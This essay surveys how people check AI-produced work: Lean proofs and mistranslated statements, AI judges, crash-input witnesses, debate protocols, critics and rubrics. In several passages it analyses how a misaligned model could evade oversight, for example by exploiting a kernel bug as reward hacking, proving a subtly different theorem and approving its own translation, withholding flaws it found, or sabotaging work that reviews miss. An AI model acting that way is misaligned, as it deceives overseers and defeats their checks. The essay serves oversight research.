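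None of this gives much reason to doubt an ordinary proof by an honest author, who would have to stumble on a malformed definition. There is more reason to doubt proofs from an AI system trained to get them accepted, because it makes a great many attempts. A kernel bug would be the most general form of reward hacking available to it, since one exploit would let it prove any statement. Kumar's Collatz disproof and Hulin's discovery show that AI assistance already helps people find such bugs, and so far it has also helped people report them.

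### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, but cannot check that the statement is the one people care about. Here is a theorem that Lean accepts:

```
theorem odd_result (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

The theorem takes a natural number `n` and a proof `h` that `n` is less than zero, and concludes that 2 + 2 = 5. The natural numbers in Lean start at zero, so no such `n` exists. The proof combines `h` with a library result that no natural number is below zero, and derives the conclusion from the contradiction. The same proof would work if the conclusion were the Riemann Hypothesis. The kernel is correct to accept the proof. The theorem is true but worthless, because it applies only to numbers that do not exist.

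An author could make this error by accident, by translating "a number less than zero" with the type for natural numbers when the original statement was about integers. In a real theorem, the contradiction might come from five technical conditions that cannot all hold together, which would be much harder to spot. Lean's conventions can also distort a statement. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. As a result, the claim that n − 1 is always less than n, which is obvious in ordinary mathematics, fails for natural numbers in Lean when n = 0.

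A reader can test for an empty theorem by asking for one example that satisfies all its assumptions. A dishonest author cannot fake the example if it comes with a formal proof that it satisfies them. But a theorem that passes this test can still be weaker than the one in the paper, or be about something slightly different.

Reading a statement, including the definitions it depends on, is usually far less work than reading its proof. It also has to be done only once, however many proofs people submit. The developers of Lean run their leaderboard for AI systems this way. They review each new problem carefully before adding it, and comparator then checks all submitted solutions automatically.

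In software, the statement to be proved is a specification of what the program should do, and someone has to write it. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes start-ups that hope to use AI and Lean to prove that programs are free of bugs. He notes that a program's designers cannot foresee everything users will do. A proof would cover only the behaviour the designers thought to specify.

### When a model translates the proof

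Mathematicians usually write a theorem and its proof in ordinary language first. AI systems now do much of the translation into Lean, which is called autoformalisation. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two goals that people often confuse. The first is to find any proof that Lean accepts for a formal statement that is already faithful. The second is to confirm the written argument, which requires every definition and step in the Lean code to correspond to the text.

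Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a proof that wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the polynomial equals 1. They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, so a user who saw the Lean code compile might have concluded that the written proof was right.

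They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced it in September 2026 with a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. The Lean code also proves another bound by a different argument from the paper's, and its version depends on a quantity that the paper's does not.

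Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has strong support, but the paper people would read to understand it still needs ordinary peer review.

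The same study also shows that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no translator can be perfect for all possible texts. This is a worst-case result, and it gives little indication of how often a good model will mistranslate an ordinary paper. The study's examples can't give a rate either, because the researchers chose them to show that mistranslation happens.

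Measuring a rate requires some way to decide whether each translation is faithful. The share of translations that compile is easy to measure and badly misleading, since the theorem about natural numbers below zero compiles too. There are three better methods, and each has a cost:

- An expert can compare the two versions. This is the standard against which researchers judge the alternatives, but it is slow, and experts miss things in long statements.
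- A model can make the comparison, or translate the Lean code back into ordinary language for someone to read. This brings back an AI judge. It can still be useful if the judge points to something checkable. When Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra about the lemma, it took under four minutes to identify the extra derivative and the part of the code responsible.
- If an expert has already written a formal version, a program can try to prove that the two statements imply each other, and the kernel can check the result. But any two theorems that have proofs imply each other trivially, even "2 + 2 = 4" and Pythagoras's theorem. The equivalence means something only if the researchers restrict the methods that its proof may use.

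A percentage of faithful translations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. In the mathematical releases by AI companies, a model may also both translate a statement and review the translation. According to noze, the Lean files from an earlier OpenAI release are labeled "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents did at least some of the reviewing. If a misaligned model controlled both steps, it could pass off a false claim without a kernel bug by proving a slightly different theorem and approving the translation.

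### Proofs in ordinary language

Without a formal version, people who want to use a proof must rely on experts or AI judges to read it, and one bad step can ruin the whole argument. If a proof has 200 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999^200, or about 82%. A kernel checks every step equally strictly, but a human or AI reader may miss an error anywhere. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI judges did poorly at changing their verdicts when a small edit changed the quality of an answer. A wrong sign in a proof is that kind of edit, so the weakness would be serious if it carries over to mathematics.

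Evidence from models that write proofs supports the same conclusion. BrokenMath, a benchmark by researchers at INSAIT in Sofia and at ETH Zurich, asks models to prove false statements. GPT-5 produced a "proof" in about 29% of cases, according to a Bulgarian news report, Novinata.bg's *Изследване на INSAIT разкрива*. Models went wrong more often on harder problems, and different prompts, agent-style reasoning and extra training all failed to solve the problem. The benchmark tests models as provers, not as judges, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. Still, a model that writes a proof of a false theorem might well accept the same argument from someone else, particularly when the question presents the theorem as true.

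Experts also need time to settle such cases. In early 2026 eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished research problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote that answers to these problems are hard to verify without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI first claimed an internal model had solved six of them, then withdrew one claim. Six claims are too few to estimate an error rate, but OpenAI had good reason to check them carefully, and its own staff could read the proofs.

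AI judges can also reject a proof without giving a reason that anyone can check. Melissa Lee, a professor at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), she quotes the model calling at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". The quote doesn't identify a faulty step. The model may have found a real error, or it may have reacted to the fame of the problem, as a sceptical person might on hearing of progress on the Riemann Hypothesis. A reader cannot tell which without going through the proof.

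When an AI judge accepts a proof, a user can try to check the verdict by asking the judge to write the proof in Lean. If the judge succeeds and the Lean statement matches the theorem, the user no longer needs the judge's opinion on whether the theorem is true, although the Lean proof may differ from the written one, as it did with the polynomial. If the judge fails, the user learns much less, because the proof may be wrong or may be too hard for the model to formalise.

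### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with formal proofs alongside ordinary-language ones. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 families, each of which could include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Most came from one fixed procedure and used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each. The exceptions included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture and a Riemann zeta function result whose write-up people edited.

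About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean proofs, according to a repository figure reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of 372. In August, OpenAI had published ten results, each with a formal proof, and accepted responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. For the October release, it called the manuscripts raw research data, warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and promised only quick corrections and more formalisations.

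The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also reports that OpenAI revised 14 others, with changes that included repairing proofs, correcting statements and updating one outdated citation. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

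The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This is a poor estimate of the error rate, since it covers only what people found in the first days, and not all of the revisions concerned errors in proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which are more than half. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, also expects people to find more errors.

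OpenAI tried roughly 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results, so the model apparently failed on most of what it attempted. Lean's kernel could sort successes from failures for results with Lean proofs, but something less reliable had to check the others. As with test suites, when most attempts fail, even a low false-accept rate can leave many wrong results among the accepted ones. OpenAI could help outsiders estimate how many by publishing the problems on which the model failed, as Sutherland has asked.

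Sorting the manuscripts by hand will be slow, partly because many are hard to read. A senior colleague of Lee's told her that, as a journal editor, he would have binned the paper on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof would show whether the theorem is true but would not make the paper clearer, and if the Navier–Stokes case is typical, the Lean proof and the paper may contain different arguments.

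OpenAI's next major announcement, on 26 October, again included both results that outsiders could check and one that they could not. It published a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems, along with a Lean proof. Two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are helping to examine the disproof. As SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports, the examiners stressed in an open letter that their participation does not certify the result. Meanwhile, anyone can run Lean's kernel on the proof, though they still have to read the formal statement. OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists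 decides whether it is correct and how to release it.

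## Verdicts that come with evidence a weaker checker can test

A formal proof can settle a theorem no matter who wrote it, but few answers come with one. An AI judge can sometimes supply a much smaller piece of evidence for its verdict. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes using a language model to look for bugs. He compiles a program with AddressSanitizer (ASan), a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory. He then uses a script of about ten lines to prompt the model to read the source code and find a way to trigger ASan. For some programs, the model succeeds more often than not.

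The input that triggers ASan is a witness. Anyone who runs the program on that input has to trust ASan, the compiler and the computer, but not the model. A crash report from ASan confirms only that the program misused memory, though, and Carlini says that some of these bugs are trivial. If the model calls a bug critical, that claim needs separate evidence.

When a model searches a program for memory errors and returns nothing, the user learns much less than when it finds one. The program may have no memory errors, the model may have missed them, or a misaligned model may have found one and not reported it. Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never their absence. Luu disputes the common conclusion that informal reasoning about a program therefore matters more than testing. An AI judge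 that reads code and reasons that it has no bugs hasn't shown their absence either, and its reasoning is harder to check than a test result.

### Which verdicts can have a witness

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, describes this asymmetry precisely. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

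A yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a fast procedure can confirm. "Does this number have a factor other than 1 and itself?" is in NP because such a factor is evidence for "yes". "Does this program crash within a million steps on some input of at most 1,000 characters?" is also in NP, because an input that causes the crash is evidence. A question belongs to *co-NP* if every "no" has evidence of this kind. "Is this program free of such crashes?" is in co-NP, because one crashing input proves that the answer is no.

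A "yes" to that last question is much harder to support. If each character can take 100 values, there are 100^1000 full-length inputs, too many to try. A formal proof may cover them all at once, but nobody knows a method that gives every crash-free program a short proof. Most complexity theorists suspect that no such method exists but haven't proved it.

Some claims of absence are easy to support, even though the hardest cases are not. "This number is prime" is a claim about every possible factor, but in 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. A program without loops or recursion obviously ends. An author who wants others to check an answer can therefore choose a form that makes checking easy.

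A witness can also support acceptance instead of rejection, depending on the claim:

| Claim with a witness | The witness | Opposite claim, which usually has none |
|---|---|---|
| This program has a memory error | An input that triggers ASan | This program has no memory errors |
| This general rule in mathematics is false | One counterexample | The rule always holds |
| This summary contradicts its source | The two conflicting passages | The summary never contradicts its source |
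| The paper cited here exists | A copy of the paper | No such paper exists |

A judge can attach the paper when it approves a citation, but can only report a failed search when it rejects one. In the other three cases, the judge can attach evidence only when it rejects an answer. Most safety questions are like those three, because an answer is safe only if nothing in it is seriously wrong.

### What a witness protects against

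Suppose a user rejects a patch only if the judge supplies an input that makes it crash. A misaligned judge can't get a good patch rejected by inventing a flaw, because the input it supplies won't cause a crash. But the judge can still let a bad patch through by not reporting its flaws.

Suppose the judge reviews 1,000 patches, 100 of them broken, and finds crashing inputs for 60. The user confirms the crashes and rejects those 60 patches. The other 940 still include 40 broken ones, or 4.3%, compared with 10% before the review. The user gets this improvement without trusting the judge. But if the judge withheld the crashing input for the most dangerous patch, the user would receive 59 inputs instead of 60 and have no reason to be suspicious.

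Adding judges helps more when they supply evidence the user can check than when they vote. If nine judges approve a patch and a tenth supplies an input that makes it crash, the patch is broken. The user needs only one judge that is honest and capable enough to find the flaw, whereas a vote needs a majority. If each judge independently finds 60% of the flaws, three judges together find 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they all miss the same flaws, three judges find no more than one judge would, so the gain depends on how different the judges are.

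### Is checking easier than doing?

Many proposals for overseeing AI are based on the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, gives an example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a model writes a whole code base, people will struggle to find the subtle bugs in it. But if another model points to a possible bug, checking whether it is real is much easier than finding it. Wei similarly notes that a website such as Instagram takes a team years to build, but a visitor can quickly see that it works.

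Some alignment researchers doubt that checking an answer is, in general, easier than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can determine whether every program stops (the halting problem). They suspect the intuition that checking is easier comes from problems in NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition.

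Defenders of the principle reply that users don't have to judge every possible program. If it isn't clear whether a model's program stops, the user can ask for a proof that it stops or for another program that obviously does. Similarly, in Cook's example, it is hard to tell from a 2,000-digit number alone that it is the product of two primes, but whoever multiplied them can show this by supplying the primes.

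This answers the halting example, but only when the user can see that something is unclear. A misaligned author would try to write code that looks obviously safe and isn't, and the user would have no reason to send it back. Defenders reply that a third party can point out the trick. People rarely find a well-hidden security hole by reading code, but they can usually confirm one after someone shows it to them. One defender looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that misbehave, and reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

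The sceptics reply that a collection of known tricks is weak evidence about how many others exist, because it contains only those that someone was able to explain. The defenders propose looking at intermediate cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. They also suggest using fields in which the truth can come out later. For example, if someone claims that a system has a security hole and reviewers can't follow the reasoning, that person can settle the matter by breaking in. Studying these cases would show how quickly checking gets harder as flaws become subtler, but not how many flaws are beyond everyone's ability to find, which is the sceptics' concern.

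Another sceptical argument compares AI work to household goods. A buyer can check that a chair is comfortable to sit on, but may not connect it with the sore neck that develops after months at a desk. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to fix such faults. AI could likewise produce work that is good in the ways people check but poor in ways they don't think to check. One reply is that testing a chair is still far easier than building one, even if the test misses something.

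Both sides can be right because they are making different claims. One is that checking is easier than doing, which helps people decide whether to delegate a task. The other is that checking is easy enough to catch every flaw that matters, a much harder standard to meet. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing it, partly because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error. If reviewers had to guarantee that a paper was correct, few would accept the job.

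How much checking is enough depends on how much damage a missed flaw can do. Suppose a review has a 10% chance of catching each attempt at sabotage. A system that makes 20 independent attempts has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of never being caught, so even a weak review can expose repeated sabotage. But a single attempt will go undetected 90% of the time. If one attempt can do irreversible damage, this review offers little protection, even if checking the work is easier than doing it.

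Leike applies the principle to research in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wants people to build an automated researcher that speeds up their progress on alignment, and he doesn't think they need to solve it once and for all. The automated researcher would produce most of the work, and people would concentrate on evaluating the results, which he claims is "a lot easier".

People would also struggle to use their own research if they couldn't evaluate it, because they couldn't persuade others that a good proposal was good. This is a reason to improve evaluation whether or not AI does the research. But sceptics worry about the opposite error, that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws. If they are right, an automated researcher would make matters worse by producing many more convincing arguments.

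In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should be especially optimistic about automating research that they can evaluate by experiment or with formal methods. They could then use a great deal of that work to help them automate the rest, which he calls "conceptual alignment research". This is more plausible than a claim about all research, because people can repeat an experiment and check a proof with a proof assistant's kernel. They have no comparable check for the claim that a plan for controlling AI contains no serious mistake, which is closer to "this program has no bugs" than to "this program has a bug".

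### Critics that must point to a flaw

Developers can train an AI judge to write criticisms instead of scores. In 2024, OpenAI published an early test of this with CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. To make training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in review, so the researchers knew where the bugs were. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

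The critics sometimes invented bugs, and an invented bug can mislead a reviewer into breaking working code. OpenAI could make them list more problems or fewer, but longer lists contained more real bugs and more invented ones. When contractors worked with a critic, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

This result supports Leike's claim that judging a reported bug is easier than finding it, because the contractors could discard some of the critic's mistakes. That ability didn't help them with bugs the critic missed. CriticGPT wrote its criticisms in ordinary language, so a contractor still had to decide whether each one was right. A criticism that only points to a line of code is weaker evidence than an input that makes the program crash.

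A critique can also leave out relevant knowledge that the model has. In 2022, OpenAI researchers found that even large models may do this when criticising their own summaries. Those models had no evident reason to hide anything, but a misaligned judge could withhold knowledge deliberately, and its users would have trouble telling whether it had done so.

By 2026, AI critics could find serious security holes in widely used software, but it was unclear how many false alarms they also raised. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with its Mythos model's severity ratings 89% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls this impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic did not report the false alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. It also cites independent tests in which a similar model detected nearly every real bug but also reported plausible-sounding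 flaws in already-fixed code.

Patched code is a good test of whether a model reports flaws that aren't there, because the original flaw is gone and any report of it must be wrong. If a test used only vulnerable code, a model that always reports a flaw would get a perfect score.

A model can report a real flaw for the wrong reasons. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, gave several models code containing a bug that Mythos had found. The bug comes from a missing check and an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that stores it. Weak models sometimes mentioned both but didn't understand how they combined to cause the bug. Stronger models that still couldn't find the bug were less likely to report one at all. He thinks this is because stronger models hallucinate less, so they don't guess at a bug they don't understand.

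If researchers scored these models only on whether they said "vulnerable", the weak models would look better than the stronger ones, but they would look worse if they had to produce a working attack. Sanfilippo's trials involved a single bug, so they don't show how common this is, but they are a good reason to ask a critic for more than a verdict.

False alarms matter most when real flaws are rare. Suppose a critic examines 10,000 functions, ten of which have a security hole. It finds nine of the ten and raises a false alarm on 2% of the remaining functions, or about 200. Only nine of its roughly 209 reports are real, so an expert who reads them all will spend most of the time on false alarms. If each report has to include an input that triggers ASan, a computer can discard the false ones before anyone reads them.

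The requirement also discards some real flaws. ASan doesn't detect when a website lets one customer see another's bank statement, so the critic would need a different witness, such as a script that logs in as one customer and retrieves the other's statement. A critic may also correctly identify a flaw but be unable to build the attack. Users can set aside reports without witnesses for an expert to read when there is time, but should trust them only as much as they trust the critic.

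### Reducing a large claim to one small step

When a claim has no short piece of evidence that a checker can test, an AI can try to support it by answering an opponent's objections. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two models defend opposing answers to a question, and a person decides which gave more true and useful information. A model gets no reward for a convincing falsehood if its opponent exposes it. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

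A long sum shows how this can save the judge work. Suppose a model claims that a million numbers add up to a certain total, and the judge has time to look at only a few of them. The opponent says the total is wrong. The judge asks the first model for the totals of the first and second halves of the list, and checks that they add up to the claimed total. If the claimed total is wrong, at least one half's total must be wrong too. The opponent picks a half with a wrong total, and they repeat the procedure on its 500,000 numbers.

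After about 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single number on the list. The judge looks it up and sees who was right. This takes about 20 additions and reading one number instead of a million. If the first model gave only correct subtotals, the opponent's choices lead to a number that the first model reported correctly. The judge doesn't need to trust either model, but at least one of them has to be honest and know the right subtotals.

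Irving, Christiano and Amodei used complexity theory to describe how far this approach could extend. A judge with limited time can settle questions in NP when one model presents evidence, and any question in PSPACE when two models debate and both play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and co-NP, so in principle debate can support "no flaw" verdicts as well as "flaw" verdicts.

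Suppose a player of a board game claims to have a strategy that always wins within 50 moves. The full strategy would be far too long to read, because it needs a reply to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent. But if both players are perfect, a judge can test the claim by having them play one game and looking at the final board. A perfect opponent would have found any flaw in the strategy, so the judge doesn't need to see other games.

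For a program, the corresponding claim is that no input makes it crash, and the opponent tries to name one that does. If a perfect opponent can't, no such input exists. A real opponent can miss one, so its failure doesn't prove the claim. The PSPACE result therefore describes ideal play, which training would have to approach. It also assumes that the judge correctly decides the small dispute left at the end.

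"AI Safety via Debate" included a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. A program acting as judge had to identify each digit from only a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels that supported their answers. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

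### When nobody can find the false step

In the million-number example, the honest opponent always knows which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the case where it doesn't, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. In debates they ran between people, a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a mistake somewhere inside it. The opponent could be sure that the conclusion was false without being able to say which step was wrong.

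Suppose a dishonest model claims that no number from 2 up to the square root of a product of two 1,000-digit primes divides that product. Fast tests can establish that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the model's opponent knows the claim is false. The model then splits the range into two halves and claims that neither contains a factor. The opponent has to pick the half that does, but it can't without factoring the number, which is practically impossible.

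If the opponent guesses, it has to guess correctly about 3,300 times in a row to reach the factor. It will almost certainly end up at a number that doesn't divide the product, so the judge will decide for the dishonest model. Here the judge could have run the fast test and skipped the debate, but most real disputes have no such test.

The dishonest model can build the argument with little effort because it doesn't need to know where the mistake is, but its opponent can't find it. The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because an honest argument may need just as many steps and look the same to an opponent who can't check them all.

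Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a remedy in 2025. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to identify the false one. The prover then chooses one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

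In the example of the two primes, the estimator can give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing the smaller factor. To show that one of these probabilities is wrong, the prover would need to know which half contains the factor, but it can't factor the number either. The prover therefore gains nothing from an argument that neither side can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, which earlier forms of debate couldn't guarantee.

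The proof assumes stability, which means roughly that the conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right isn't stable. If each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance, but if each step is certain, the whole argument is too. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point per step, too small for the debaters to detect, can therefore change the conclusion from doubtful to certain.

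Prover-estimator debate doesn't help an honest prover whose only argument fails if one step is slightly weaker than it seemed. The prover needs a more robust argument, such as one with several lines of support, and some true claims may not have one. A long mathematical proof depends on every step, though a proof assistant's kernel can check them all. It is harder to say whether the arguments people need about the safety of AI systems are robust. The theorem behind this kind of debate can't settle that, or whether training would produce models that play well enough for its guarantee to apply.

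### What experiments on debate have found

In the best-known debate experiment with language models, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, two models argued for different answers to questions about stories that they could read and the judges could not. One answer was right and the other was wrong. The models supported their answers with quotations, and a program marked a quotation as verified if its words appeared in the story.

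Given only the question and the two possible answers, model judges were right 48% of the time, no better than chance, and human judges 60%. With debate, the models were right 76% of the time and the people 88%. The debaters could still choose misleading quotations, so the verified text didn't settle the question by itself, but it stopped them from inventing evidence. The experiment tests whether debate can inform judges who lack information. It provides weaker evidence about judges who have all the information but aren't clever enough to use it.

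A later study by researchers at Google DeepMind found that debate did better than a single adviser assigned at random to defend the right or the wrong answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information. These mixed results are a weakness for oversight, because people who supervise a stronger AI system often have the relevant code or data but can't work out what it means.

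In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play several oversight games and rated them in Elo points, the scale used for chess players. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system was 400 points stronger than the weakest overseer, with intermediate models in between where that helped. The estimate was about 52% for debate and 10% for a game in which the overseer had to spot a backdoor in code (a hidden way for an attacker to get in).

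These percentages are extrapolated from games between models, so the exact values shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The games also differ in more than one way. But the low figure for backdoors fits the case for witnesses, because the overseer in that game had to find the flaw without anyone pointing it out. The figure for debate is much higher, but a false claim would still often win.

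## Rubrics and sample audits

Most answers come with neither a proof nor a witness, but an expert with enough time could usually tell whether an answer, such as a page of medical advice, is good. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that much of the difficulty in overseeing AI comes from the number of actions to check. People would eventually understand any particular action, but AI systems take too many for anyone to spend that long on each.

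People can save time with a partial check in two ways. With a rubric, they check some properties of every answer. With a *sample audit*, they check only some of the answers but examine those in full, usually by having an expert review a random selection.

### Turning one judgment into many

In one example from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a doctor should give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting acidosis too fast is dangerous, so the reference answer is to start with about 150. A language model turned that answer into a rubric of seven weighted items.

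| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 |
| Shows the calculation that gives 780 mEq | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 |
| Says that the blood values indicate severe acidosis | 2 |
| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risk of overcorrection | −1 |

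An AI judge decides whether a response meets each item. The score is the total weight of the items the response meets, divided by the total weight available. Leaving aside the small penalty, the weights add up to 22, so a response that does everything except show its calculation scores 19/22, or 86%.

The question "Does the response recommend about 150 mEq?" leaves the judge much less room for interpretation than "Is this good advice?", and a person can check the verdict in seconds. People could more easily disagree about whether a response really explains the partial correction. Choosing the rubric's items and weights also takes judgment, and in this case a model chose them.

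*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, does the same on a much larger scale. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a rubric, written with one of the paper's authors and structured as a tree. The root is the claim that the agent has reproduced the paper, the branches are the paper's main contributions, and the leaves are pass-or-fail requirements. The researchers split the requirements until an expert could review each one in under 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 in total. Before grading, they ran each agent's code on a fresh machine so that the judge could tell results the code produced from results the agent had typed into a file.

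### How closely AI judges match experts

To test their judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand. The judge, which ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. (F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that are right with the share of true passes it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The score was highest, at 0.94, on items about whether a result matches the paper, which are the most like checking an answer against a key. It was 0.72 on items about whether the source code correctly implements something.

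A cheaper version of PaperBench grades only the source code. For one of the models tested, scores on this version correlated weakly with scores on the full benchmark (0.48, where 1 is perfect), so a rubric that covers only the code is a poor guide to whether the replication works.

HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations, for which physicians wrote about 48,000 rubric items. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, judging whether responses met these items, reached a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met." Physicians marked 77% of items as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 77% accurate but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. Agreement between the judge and the physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement among the physicians.

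Agreement rates reported in 2026 for other fields are somewhat higher. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, an AI judge agreed with three legal experts on about 79% of items. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a panel of three models agreed with financial analysts on 84.8% of 4,052 items, while the analysts agreed with each other on 81.1%. When the question is only whether a response meets a rubric item, an AI judge can now agree with an expert about as often as another expert does.

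A rubric also makes the judge better. According to *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between a judge's scores and expert grades rose from 0.204 without the rubric to 0.627 with it. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt for scoring without the rubric, so a better prompt might have raised the lower figure.

### What the items leave out

A response to the bicarbonate question could meet every item, then recommend a lethal injection of potassium, and still score 100%, because no item concerns potassium. It would outscore the safe response that didn't show its calculation.

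In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss errors. They took a model's answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench, and had another model insert a single error into each without seeing the rubrics, such as a wrong dose or a drug the patient should not take. Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers, two for each answer, and in 80.3% of the reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The original and altered answers often got the same score under the rubrics. In one example, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose.

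Rubrics worked best when an item named the fact in question. In a separate test on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, the most specific rubrics separated the harder pairs with an AUROC of 0.792. Without the items that check specific facts, the AUROC fell to 0.662 and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Farrow and colleagues found that adding items for known types of error helped, but someone has to think of the error first. Looking up an answer's claims in reference sources caught some of the remaining errors. Both remedies also flagged some of the original answers, so they would cause false rejects.

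The gap comes partly from how people and models write rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to items that reward a response for containing something. Only 8.6% went to items that require the judge to verify a claim or that penalise unwanted content. HealthBench's physicians did better, giving 76.1% of the weight to the first kind and 22.5% to the second. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might go wrong.

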